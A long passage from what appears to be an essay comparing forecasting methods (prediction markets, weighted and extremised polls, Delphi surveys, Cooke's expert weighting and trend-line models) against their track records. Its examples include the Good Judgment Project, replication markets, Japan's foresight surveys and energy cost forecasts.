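Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders have bought, e is about 2.718, and b controls how fast the price moves. The price starts at $50. With b set to 250, a trader who buys 100 "yes" shares raises the price to $59.87 and pays about $55 a share. With b at 50, the same purchase would raise the price to about $88.

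Those 100 shares pay $10,000 if the event happens, so the trader makes about $4,500 if it does and loses about $5,500 if it doesn't. A trader who believes the chance is 60% therefore expects to gain about $500. Every further share would cost more than $60, so the trader does best by stopping when the price matches their belief. The market's operator covers the program's losses, which can reach b × ln 2 × $100, or about $17,300 on a single question with these settings.

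### How a prediction poll combines its answers

A prediction poll produces no market price, so its organisers have to combine many probabilities into one. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure for this, tuned on questions from an earlier year. It keeps only the newest 20% of forecasts, because older ones miss recent news. It then gives each forecaster a weight between 0.1 and 1 based on past accuracy and raises that weight to the fourth power, so a forecaster weighted 1 counts 16 times as much as one weighted 0.5. Finally, it pushes the weighted average towards 0 or 1, a step called extremising.

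Suppose 15 people forecast whether Tern will stay above 4%. Twelve of them answered weeks ago, and their answers average 45%. The newest three answers are 72%, 50% and 58%. The person who answered 72% has a weight of 1, and the other two have weights of 0.5.

| Step | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Average all 15 answers | 48% |
| Keep only the newest three | 60% |
| Weight them by past accuracy | 70% |
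| Extremise with a = 2 | 84% |

The last step converts the weighted average p to p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a). With p at 0.7 and a at 2, this is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. Setting a to 1 leaves p unchanged, and larger values move it closer to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

The formula raises the odds to the power a. When a is 2, a forecast of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, becomes 49 to 9, or about 84%. This is correct if two people start from even odds and each sees a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Averaging their forecasts leaves the result at 70%. If both had read the same article, 70% would be correct and 84% would be overconfident. Developers may often rely on the same evidence in this way.

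A poorly chosen value of a can greatly increase the error. If Tern falls below 4%, the squared error is 0.71 for the extremised forecast and 0.23 for the plain average. The value therefore has to come from past questions of a similar kind. The tournament organisers had more than a hundred new questions in most years, but a comparable set of ten-year technology questions with known answers would be hard to find.

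### A tournament of geopolitical questions

The main experiments took place between 2011 and 2015 in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. The tournament's questions covered topics such as elections, treaties and the spread of Ebola, and each had a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer.

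*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports the first large comparison. The experiment randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a double-auction prediction market, a prediction poll answered alone, or a prediction poll answered in teams. Participants forecast 261 events over two seasons. Penn Today adds that teams had up to 15 members and that the experiment excluded superforecasters. Traders competed on play-money earnings, and poll forecasters competed on Brier scores.

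In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll answers. Team polls beat prices once the researchers favoured recent answers, weighted people by past performance and moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Their lead was largest early in long-running questions. Atanasov said in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that the reduction in errors was 10–20%. The double auction's Brier score in the second season was 0.245, according to Atanasov and colleagues, so a reduction of that size would give the team polls a score of roughly 0.20 to 0.22. The tournament used the doubled scale, on which answering 50% every time scores 0.5.

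This result doesn't isolate the effect of asking people rather than having them trade, because team members could share what they knew and traders could not. The groups also contained different people, although random assignment makes that less of a concern.

Dana and colleagues removed both differences by using the same people for both methods. They required 535 market participants to state a probability each time they placed an order. The data covered 113 yes-or-no questions that stayed open for 102 days on average.

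| Forecast | Brier score (doubled scale) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Stated beliefs, simple average | 0.283 |
| Newest 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| Newest beliefs, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, extremised | 0.210 |
| Average of the price and the extremised beliefs | 0.210 |

The score for traders' beliefs improved from 0.283 to 0.210 solely because of how the researchers combined them. The final lead over the market is small enough to be chance, and is equivalent to assigning the right answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%. Averaging prices with beliefs also scored 0.210, but it beat prices alone on 85% of the questions. That is very unlikely to be chance, so traders evidently knew things that their trades didn't convey.

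Participants saw the latest price and the open offers before they stated a belief, so their answers already drew on information from the market. The phrase "just asking" in the paper's subtitle therefore oversimplifies the method. The participants were also unusually educated and committed volunteers, and the ten most active placed about a third of all orders.

In the first half of each question's life, beliefs were more accurate than prices, scoring 0.232 against 0.271 (lower is better). In the second half, prices were slightly more accurate, at 0.185 against 0.191. Dana and colleagues estimate that the two methods are equally accurate about three months before the answer arrives if the spread is close to zero, and nearer to the date if the spread is wide. They suspected that market prices were missing the opinions of people whose orders were never matched. But adding those people's beliefs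 to the poll didn't improve it, so it is still unclear why the market was less accurate early on.

Early prices were also too high. Only about a quarter of contracts priced between $41 and $50 in the first half of a question's run paid out. Most questions asked whether something would happen before a deadline, so traders were overestimating the chance of change. People who follow a new technology are prone to the same mistake, which the persistence forecast avoids because it assumes no change.

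### Who forecasts matters more than the method

The double auction was less accurate than an automated market maker. In the third season, Atanasov and colleagues compared the two on 147 questions, with over 650 people randomly assigned to each. The market maker scored 0.211 and the double auction 0.245, where lower is better. The gap was largest on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened, the conditions Hanson designed the market maker to handle.

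For the fourth season, the project therefore used the market maker and compared it with team polls on 136 questions. It ran each method with both a large ordinary crowd and a small crowd of superforecasters, people who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season.

| Method | Large ordinary crowd | Small elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
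| Team prediction poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Using the elite crowd lowered the Brier score by about 0.045, while switching from a market to a poll lowered it by 0.015, which could be due to chance. Much of the poll's lead among the elite came from extremising, which moves forecasts closer to 0 or 1. Extremising the elite market's prices improved their score from 0.173 to 0.161.

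Even an unweighted average of the elite forecasters' answers scored 0.166, beating the best combination of the large crowd's answers. Two teams, or about 24 to 28 people, were enough to keep that lead. The elite forecasters were mostly not randomly assigned to a method, and many chose to stay with the polls they already knew, so the comparison between methods is less reliable for them.

Identifying skilled forecasters requires a track record. Atanasov estimated in Scientific American that about 20 scored questions were enough to start weighting someone's answers. Forecasters' rankings were also more stable from one season to the next in polls (correlation 0.38) than in markets (0.20). Luck can affect market rankings more because a single bet can produce most of a trader's profit for the year, while one forecast barely changes an average score over a hundred questions.

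A developer survey could easily build this record by adding a prediction poll to its popularity poll. It could ask each respondent for the probability that, say, Go's share will be above 15% in next year's edition, then check the answers against its own results. It would need to recognise the same people a year later, but most of Stack Overflow's respondents have an account on the site. After a few years, the survey could publish the forecasts of its most accurate respondents alongside the technologies that other respondents say they want to use.

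### Markets on technology and science

IARPA also funded SciCast, a prediction market on science and technology, subjects much closer than geopolitics to the question of which tools will last. George Mason University ran it for about two years in the mid-2010s, using an automated market maker. Traders could link questions, for example by raising the probability that electric cars would reach a sales target only on condition that batteries fell below a certain price. This is a sensible way to forecast technologies, which often depend on one another. But two years is too short to test whether a technology endures, and SciCast was not a randomised comparison of a market with a poll.

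In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets that Google, Ford and an unnamed maker of basic materials ran on their own products. The markets had few traders, weak rewards and employees with a stake in the outcomes, but they still improved on the companies' expert forecasts, with mean squared errors as much as 25% lower. Google's prices were too optimistic, though the inefficiencies in these markets generally shrank as traders gained experience. Trading against colleagues seems to correct some of the insiders' optimism, which a poll would not do.

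These markets are hard to keep going. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwarz, 2024) reports that Google has hosted two internal prediction platforms over two decades, and that the first failed. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, said one reason for stopping a project there was that the questions worth asking were so sensitive that "anybody who looks at the auction is now an insider" under securities law (quoted by Atanasov and colleagues). A prediction poll can avoid this because its organisers don't have to show participants the combined forecast.

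The best comparison of markets with surveys in a technical field concerns replication, which means repeating a published study with new participants to see whether the result is the same. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Researchers first estimated in a survey the probability that each finding would replicate. They then traded on the same findings for ten days to two weeks, through an automated market maker, with tokens that were converted into money. Forecasts of at least 50% counted as predictions that the finding would replicate.

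| Result | Market | Survey average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 75 of 103 (73%) | 68 of 103 (66%) |
| Correct when predicting success | 47 of 72 | 48 of 81 |
| Correct when predicting failure | 28 of 31 | 20 of 22 |
| Average gap between forecast and outcome | 0.384 | 0.423 |

The difference between 73% and 66% could be chance, but the difference in the last row probably isn't. It arose because market prices were further from 50%. Survey forecasts can also be moved further from 50%. When the researchers rounded each person's answer to yes or no and used the share of yeses as the forecast, the survey's gap fell to 0.39, close to the market's.

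Both methods were too optimistic. The predicted replication rate was 63% in the market and 61% in the survey, but only 49% of the findings replicated. When these researchers doubted that a finding in their own field would replicate, they were nearly always right, but they were right much less often when they expected it to replicate. If practitioners judge technologies the same way, a poll's predictions of failure are more reliable than its predictions of success.

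A simple rule based on p-values did about as well as either method. Every original study reported a p-value, which measures how surprising its data would be if there were no real effect. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 74% of the findings with a p-value below 0.005 replicated, against 28% of the rest. Predicting that only the findings below 0.005 would replicate would therefore have been correct for 75 of 103 findings, the same as the market. Market prices are more detailed than the rule's yes-or-no predictions, and they correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58 against 0.46). Still, anyone deciding whether to build a market should first check how well a simple rule predicts.

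Chandrashekar and colleagues tested both methods on 28 replications and got weaker results. The market and the survey each predicted 18 correctly, or 64%. Since 16 of the 28 findings replicated, predicting success every time would have got 57% right. On the ordinary scale, the market's Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24, both slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Chandrashekar and colleagues question whether a market's small advantage is worth its extra cost. They also note that the survey always came before trading, which may have affected its accuracy.

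A third test had a similar result. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared a team that used surveys and markets with a team that used structured group discussion, and checked both against 37 replications. The markets classified 73% correctly and the discussion groups 68%. Both scored 0.76 on a measure of ranking, so a finding that replicated had a higher forecast than one that didn't about three times in four. Charles Twardy, who had earlier led SciCast, ran the market team (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026).

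### Forecasts five or ten years ahead

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that closed within months. The median question in the Good Judgment Project lasted 82 days, and half lasted between 40 and 153 days. A company choosing a programming language for a ten-year project needs a forecast for a period about 45 times as long as that median. Atanasov and colleagues list long-term trends among the subjects that still need testing.

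Markets have particular difficulty with distant events because a contract ties up money until it pays. Suppose everyone agrees that a new language has a 5% chance of reaching some level of use, so a contract that pays $100 if it does is worth $5. Betting against the language costs $100 minus the contract's price. The table shows when betting for or against the language would earn more, on average, than savings at 4% a year.

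| Time until the contract pays | Buying beats savings if the price is below | Betting against beats savings if the price is above |
|---|---|---|
| 82 days | $4.96 | $5.83 |
| 2 years | $4.62 | $12.17 |
| 5 years | $4.11 | $21.92 |
| 10 years | $3.38 | $35.82 |

If enthusiasts push the price of a ten-year $100 contract to $30 when the technology has a 5% chance of enduring, a sceptic has to put up $70 to collect $95 on average. That is a gain of 36% over ten years, when savings would earn 48%, so the sceptic does better to leave the price alone, even though it is six times too high. The price of an unlikely event can stay too high by more than it can stay too low, because betting against the event takes far more money than betting on it. Errors therefore tend to pull prices towards $50. Since most new technologies fail, a long-dated market would probably overstate the chances of nearly every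 technology listed.

Real prices show the same pattern. Maresca summarises Page and Clemen (2013), who studied more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a betting exchange. Prices were fairly accurate close to the deadline, but with more than 100 days to go they were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points at prices equivalent to 20% and 80%. Some of that error could instead arise because forecasters know less about distant events.

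The two largest exchanges now pay interest on money held in contracts, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025, so no contract has yet run for much more than two years under such a policy. To test the effect of interest sooner, Maresca had groups of ten AI traders, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, trade in 400 simulated markets on events with a true chance of 5% or 95%. Telling the traders that the event was two years away instead of four days away made prices less accurate by 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in theory. Paying interest removed about 83% of that effect and raised the share of the traders' wealth in the market from 17% to 62%.

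This is encouraging, but the simulation left out much of what makes long markets hard. Maresca dropped cautious traders after a trial run because they rarely took part, though a distant payoff would deter them most. The "two years" were also just a label on ten rounds of trading, so no news arrived and nobody got bored. Interest payments don't fully solve the problem in real markets either. The exchanges pay interest on a contract's current value, so a trader whose $50 contract falls to $25 earns half as much, and someone who could have held stocks instead gives up more than 4% a year.

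Trading is also likely to be thin for most of a ten-year contract's life. An automated market maker would keep quoting a price, but its operator would have to set aside money for a decade to cover losses. Play money doesn't remove the difficulty. Traders in the Good Judgment Project had limited play money and attention, and Atanasov and colleagues suggest that they preferred questions that would pay out soon.

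The market also needs a way to decide who won. A contract written in 2022 on Julia's share in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey would have had no figure to settle it, because Julia wasn't in the 2025 table. A contract on the "wanted" percentage would have been open to dispute within a year, when the survey changed "wanted" to "desired". Traders who expect such disputes will pay less for either side. The exchange also has to last as long as the contract, and Intrade closed in 2013.

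Prediction polls don't tie up money, but their forecasts take just as long to score. Twenty ten-year questions asked today would not give forecasters a track record until 2036. A poll could instead ask for the chance that a technology will still be above 4% after one, three and ten years, and use the one-year scores to weight the ten-year answers. This would work only if people who forecast the next year well also forecast the next decade well, and the tournament provides no evidence on whether they do. For established languages, one-year scores would hardly separate good forecasters from bad ones, because the persistence forecast already does well. Questions about technologies whose use is changing quickly, such as AI coding agents, would be more useful.

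## Structured expert panels scored against outcomes

Some long-range expert forecasts are now old enough to score. Since 1971, Japan's government has asked researchers about every five years to forecast developments thirty years ahead, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Other researchers have checked forecasts from old books and military reports. These records are the nearest thing to a test of foresight over the life of a technology.

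### Rounds and feedback in a Delphi survey

In a Delphi survey, organisers put the same questions to a group of experts at least twice and show them a summary of the group's answers in between. The experts answer separately, so a famous professor can't talk the others round, though the summary may still pull people towards the majority. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) describes the Japanese version, which the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run since the fifth survey:

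1. Panels of specialists write a list of topics. Each describes an achievement, such as the development of an HIV vaccine.
2. Researchers across the country say how important each topic is and when they expect it to happen.
3. NISTEP calculates the median year and the span that contains the middle half of the answers.
4. The same people see these figures and answer again. The new median is the forecast.

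For the twelfth survey, eight panels chose about 836 topics covering the period up to 2055, and both rounds took place in the summer of 2024, according to NISTEP's *Request for Cooperation with the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024).

The second round mostly makes the experts look more certain. Suppose seven of them expect a technology in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2060. After seeing that the median is 2035, the first expert moves to 2031 and the last to 2045. The median stays at 2035, but the answers now span 15 years instead of 32, though nobody has learned anything new about the technology. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, measured the effect in a real survey. The median moved on about a fifth of the topics, usually to a date two or three years later, and the spread of answers shrank to around five years on about half of the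 topics.

Experts could learn more from each other if they saw the reasons for forecasts as well as the dates. *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, Cuhls and Wright, 2022) found that the organisers of these surveys, which averaged about 2,000 participants, were weak at collecting people's reasons and passing them on between rounds. A respondent who sees only that colleagues disagree can't tell whether those colleagues have information the respondent lacks.

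The median can also hide a minority whose forecasts were more accurate. Japanese experts answered the sixth survey just before a team in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from a body cell, in February 1997. Their median date for cloning livestock this way was 2015. Some respondents may have expected it much sooner, but the median wouldn't show that unless half of them did.

### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

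A Delphi median gives every expert's estimate equal weight. The classical model, devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they judge uncertainty well. Forecasting tournaments also weight people by their record, but building that record takes months. In Cooke's procedure, the analyst builds it in a single session by including questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't.

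For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Suppose Ana and Ben answer ten questions about programming. One asks what percentage of last month's job adverts mentioned Tern, and the true figure is 7%. Ana answers 10%, 11% and 12%, so the truth falls below her whole range. Ben answers 3%, 5% and 9%, so it falls between his median and his high value. The analyst counts where the truth fell for each expert across all ten questions.

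| | Expected from a perfectly calibrated expert | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth below the low value | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Between the low value and the median | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Between the median and the high value | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Truth above the high value | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Calibration score | | 0.014 | 0.68 |
| Information score | | 1.26 | 0.36 |
| Calibration × information | | 0.018 | 0.25 |
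| Share of the weight | | 7% | 93% |

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The analyst calculates 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers in each band and p is the expected share, and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Ana's total is 10.6, which gives her a calibration score of 0.014, and Ben's is 1.5, which gives him a score of 0.68.

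Calibration alone would reward experts for giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a score for narrowness. For the question about job adverts, the answers run from 3% to 12%. The analyst adds a tenth of that width at each end, giving a span of 2.1% to 12.9%, and calculates Σ p ln(p/r), where r is the fraction of the span that each of the expert's bands covers. The table assumes that Ana's and Ben's scores on this question are typical of all ten.

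Ana's answers are more than three times as informative as Ben's, but her calibration score is about one-fiftieth of his, so Ben gets nearly all the weight. If Ana then gives Tern an 80% chance of staying above 4% for ten years and Ben gives it 40%, the plain average is 60% but the weighted forecast is 43%. Many analysts also set a minimum calibration score, often 0.05, and would leave Ana out.

The method depends on the test questions. Knowing what is in last month's job adverts is some evidence of judgement about programming languages, but it may be weak evidence of an ability to forecast the next ten years. Ten questions is also a small number, so one or two different outcomes would change the experts' weights a good deal.

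### What became of Japan's topics

About twenty years after each Japanese Delphi survey, expert panels sort its topics into fully realised, partly realised and not realised. The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, published the results for the first five surveys in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). The topic counts come from Yokoo.

| Survey published | Topics | Judged in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
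|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

NISTEP usually reports that about 70% of topics came true. Weighting these rows by the number of topics gives 71%, but only about 18% were fully realised and 53% were partly realised. Counting each partial success as half lowers the rate to about 44%.

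Yokoo explains that "partly realised" covers two different situations. Either some of what the topic described has happened and some hasn't, or the topic has come true on one reading of its wording but not clearly on others. The second rule is generous, because a vague topic has more possible readings than a precise one and so more ways to count as partly realised.

NISTEP also didn't compare the year experts had forecast with the year a topic came true, because the latter is often hard to determine. When the panels reviewed all five surveys in 2009, a topic forecast for 1987 that came true in 2005 would therefore have counted as a success. There is also no baseline to compare the 70% with.

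The share of fully realised topics fell from 28% to 10%, probably in large part because the topics changed rather than because the panels lost skill. Later surveys had more topics about scientific understanding and about a technology coming into wide use. The Institute for Future Engineering notes that wide use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so panels often rate these topics as "partly" realised. This is a problem for people choosing a technology, because they want to know whether it will be widely used.

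Results varied by field. Health, life science, environment and safety topics did well when partial successes were counted. Information and communications topics did best on full realisation, while transport and energy topics did badly by either measure. Topics that experts expected to be realised soon were also realised more often than topics they expected late.

Experts seem to have been too cautious about biology. Yokoo's Japanese article *Have the Technologies Listed in Past Foresight Surveys Been Realised?* (2010) examines topics from the 1992 survey that experts didn't expect to be realised until 2010 or later. Panels judged that 29 of the 46 life science topics had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009, compared with only one or two each in energy and in space. But one of biology's most persistent topics is preventing cancer from spreading through the body, which experts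 put 15 to 20 years in the future in each survey, including the ninth.

Other topics failed because a different technology met the same need. In 1992 experts expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004, but the internet made it pointless. They also expected large amorphous silicon solar panels with an efficiency above 20% by 2004. Those panels never arrived, though solar power spread widely using other kinds. In communications, alternative technologies caused around 30% of the failures in the fourth and fifth surveys. The experts were right that networks and solar power would matter, but a company that had invested in the technologies they named would have lost its money.

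Even a topic in the "fully realised" column may not have endured. Panels judged that Japan had basically built the emergency medical system described in the early surveys, but a similar topic came back in the ninth survey because the existing system no longer met the country's needs. A judge who records only that something arrived would miss this.

The newest assessment, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the Status of Realization of Future Science and Technology* (2023), covers topics from the fifth to seventh surveys and again found that about 70% were fully or partly realised. Staff first searched press releases and news reports for evidence on 1,596 topics, then sent the doubtful ones to NISTEP's network of experts. Specialists settled the rest. This is a better procedure than asking a panel for its impressions, though the final judges included people who had worked on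 earlier foresight exercises and may have sympathised with the forecasters. The result is also not fully comparable with the earlier 70%, because the new batch included 147 topics from the fifth survey that earlier judges had marked as failures.

None of these rates counts the technologies that nobody put on the list. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Trends in Foresight on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, searched the surveys for topics that mention AI:

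| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics mentioning AI | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The count follows the booms and slumps in AI's reputation. It reached zero in 2010, shortly before the advances in neural networks that led to today's systems. Some topics may have described the same abilities in other words, so the search probably exaggerates the gap. But the thousands of experts can only answer questions chosen by a few dozen panel members, who seem to have picked topics partly by fashion, much as Gartner's analysts do.

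### Old forecasts checked by later researchers

Studies of published forecasts have found hit rates from 14% to over 80%. Much of that range comes from how the researchers scored the forecasts.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists rate 100 forecasts from a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which listed technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. The panel judged fewer than half to be good forecasts that had come true by then. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in the other fields. The 100 forecasts covered nine fields, however, so the 80% figure may rest on only a dozen or so.

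The harshest result comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). The study counted a dated forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, an event predicted in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones, even though the rule gives longer forecasts a wider window. Of the nine attributes tested, only the forecasting method and the length of the forecast made a statistically significant difference, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Forecasters in the study were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

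Checking forecasts this way is slow. A related study by the consultancy BryceTech used 2,016 documents to check whether predicted events had happened, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The study included only forecasts that named a technology, an event and a time frame. A forecast that robotics will become more important would have been useless for this purpose, because almost anything could confirm it.

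*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), the most favourable study, assessed 81 forecasts of military technology around 2020. The forecasts came from works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army scored the forecasts on subjects they knew, using a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Albright had found the same gap between computing and everything else, and suggested that steady trends in the cost and power of computers had made them easier to predict.

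The scoring was lenient in several ways. A technology counted if it was working in a tested prototype, on sale or in experimental use anywhere in the world, so a forecast could come true even if no army adopted the technology. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible if research succeeds" into "will", and left out statements too vague to judge. They run the Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending. However, the assessors worked about two years before 2020, so some technologies still had time to arrive.

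Some forecasts on the list also contradict each other. One author predicted that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, while another predicted that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. Forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflicted in the same way. The 81 forecasts therefore could not all come true, and a general reading them in 1999 would have had to choose which to believe.

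Much of the gap between 14% and 76% could come from how the studies treat dates. Suppose a forecaster in 1996 predicted a new missile for 2020 and an army fielded it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success because the missile existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because their window for this forecast runs from late 2012 to early 2027. Their rule would probably suit someone planning which missile to buy in 2010, while Kott and Perconti's makes more sense for judging whether the missile will exist at all.

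Two smaller tests, both summarised by Kott and Perconti, are closer to the question of what endures. Halal (2013) asked when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, and forecasts made ten years ahead were typically off by one to three years. That is a good result, but the dates when technologies reached 30% also seem to have come from expert opinion. Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked 18 scenarios for mental health care from 1981. The panel had expected half of them to happen by 2011 and the other half not to. It was right about 13, a score that tossing a coin would match or beat about one time in twenty.

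Luke Muehlhauser reviewed studies of long-range forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), and concluded that they show very little about how well people can forecast decades ahead. Most old forecasts were too vague to judge and gave no probabilities, and researchers seldom had a simple baseline to compare them with. Newer projects, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, collect probabilities from the start, but their long-range forecasts can't be checked for years.

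### Experts and trend lines on the cost of energy

Cost forecasts are much easier to score than topic forecasts, because the error in a predicted number can be measured. In 2015 Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and colleagues surveyed 163 wind power specialists. Their median forecast was that the cost of wind electricity would fall from its 2014 level by 24–30% by 2030 and 35–41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm. They saw a 10% chance that it would fall by more than 40% by 2030.

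Costs then fell far faster than the panel had predicted. Wiser and colleagues reported this in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* (2021), along with a new survey of 140 specialists, who expected 2050 costs to be about half of what the 2015 panel had expected.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the error. If the 2014 cost is set at 100, the 2015 panel expected a cost of about 62 in 2050, which makes the newer forecast about 31. The middle of the new panel's range was a further fall of 43%, which implies that the cost around 2020 was about 54. By this estimate, which combines onshore and offshore wind, wind electricity was already cheaper around 2020 than the first panel had expected it to be in 2050. The cost had fallen by roughly 46% in five or six years, more than the fall to which the first panel had given a 10% chance over sixteen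 years.

So the panel was too pessimistic about its own technology and too sure of itself, whereas specialists are usually criticized for optimism. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, found that people who rated themselves most expert were the most hopeful about their subjects, and therefore argued that a broad Delphi survey is safer than a small panel of specialists. Perhaps specialists overestimate the chance that a new invention will work and underestimate how cheap an existing one can become through mass production. The Japanese energy topics, many of which called for breakthroughs, fit the first half of that explanation.

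Meng, Way and colleagues ran the most useful comparison, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021). They compared the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies with earlier expert forecasts and with forecasts they produced from simple models that used only the data available at the time.

The models were two kinds of trend line. Under one, often called Moore's law, a cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Under the other, Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, a solar panel that costs $100 will cost $80 after one doubling and about $51 after three. Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, which can be wrong.

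Overall, the models were more accurate than the experts. Both underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, probably because government policies and growing markets changed the whole sector. The experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the models when forecasting costs for 2030, even though their past forecasts had been less accurate. The wind panel made the same mistake, and averaging more specialists wouldn't have fixed it, since nearly all of them erred in the same direction.

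Extrapolation does better here than it did with the developer surveys. Energy costs have been measured over a long period and have mostly moved in one direction, whereas the mix of people behind each language's share keeps changing. Extrapolation depends on the quality of past data, and most young technologies have very little.

### Setting priorities and steering money

Many people who run Delphi surveys would say that hit rates don't measure what the surveys are for. Cuhls (2016) describes Japanese foresight as a way for people in science and technology to communicate about the future. Governments have valued national exercises for their promise to identify the technologies that deserve money, as Keenan (2003) notes about the British programme. The US National Academies went further and stated that accuracy is desirable but not necessarily required for a successful forecast.

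This argument has some merit. Japanese panels sometimes list rival technologies that can't all succeed, as Yokoo points out, and include ambitious topics to learn what researchers think of them. A survey that scored 100% would probably have asked only about developments that were already likely. But a ministry that funds a technology because experts expect it within ten years is relying on that date being right, whatever the organisers intended.

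The experts' priorities also change a good deal between surveys. In 2019 Japanese experts gave a lightweight sensor for detecting infections an importance of 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 2. In a follow-up in 2021, after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, they gave it 1.44 and it rose to sixth place. Koiwai's article on the twelfth survey, *Coexistence by Merging and Crossing Boundaries* (2026), reports that only one of the latest top five topics was in the top ten in 2021, and that the top topic is now the recycling of materials in battery manufacturing. Some of this is because the list of topics changed between surveys. Still, the ratings seem to reflect what worried researchers at the time, which limits their use for a plan meant to last thirty years.

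Funding also makes the hit rate harder to interpret. NISTEP ran the twelfth survey partly to supply evidence for the government's science and innovation plan. If ministries fund the topics that experts rate highly, some of those topics will come true because of the survey. Yokoo found that topics with low importance ratings came true less often. This could be because money followed the ratings, or because experts were good at spotting worthwhile ideas.

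Looking at where each topic was first achieved could show whether highly rated topics came true more often mainly because Japan funded them. The Scottish team that cloned Dolly, for example, didn't depend on a Japanese ministry considering cloning important. If highly rated topics still came true more often than the rest when only foreign achievements counted, Japanese funding could not be the main reason. Judges already gather press releases and news reports for each topic, so they could record the country with little extra work.

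## What AI researchers thought of their own methods

Surveys of AI researchers often ask what they think of their field's methods, whereas Japan's Delphi surveys ask experts when a development will happen. The AI surveys are therefore the closest match to polls of developers about programming languages. The most disputed method is *scaling up*, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Surveys in 2022 and 2025 asked researchers about it, and AI systems have changed enough since then to allow some test of their answers.

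### Views on scaling in 2022

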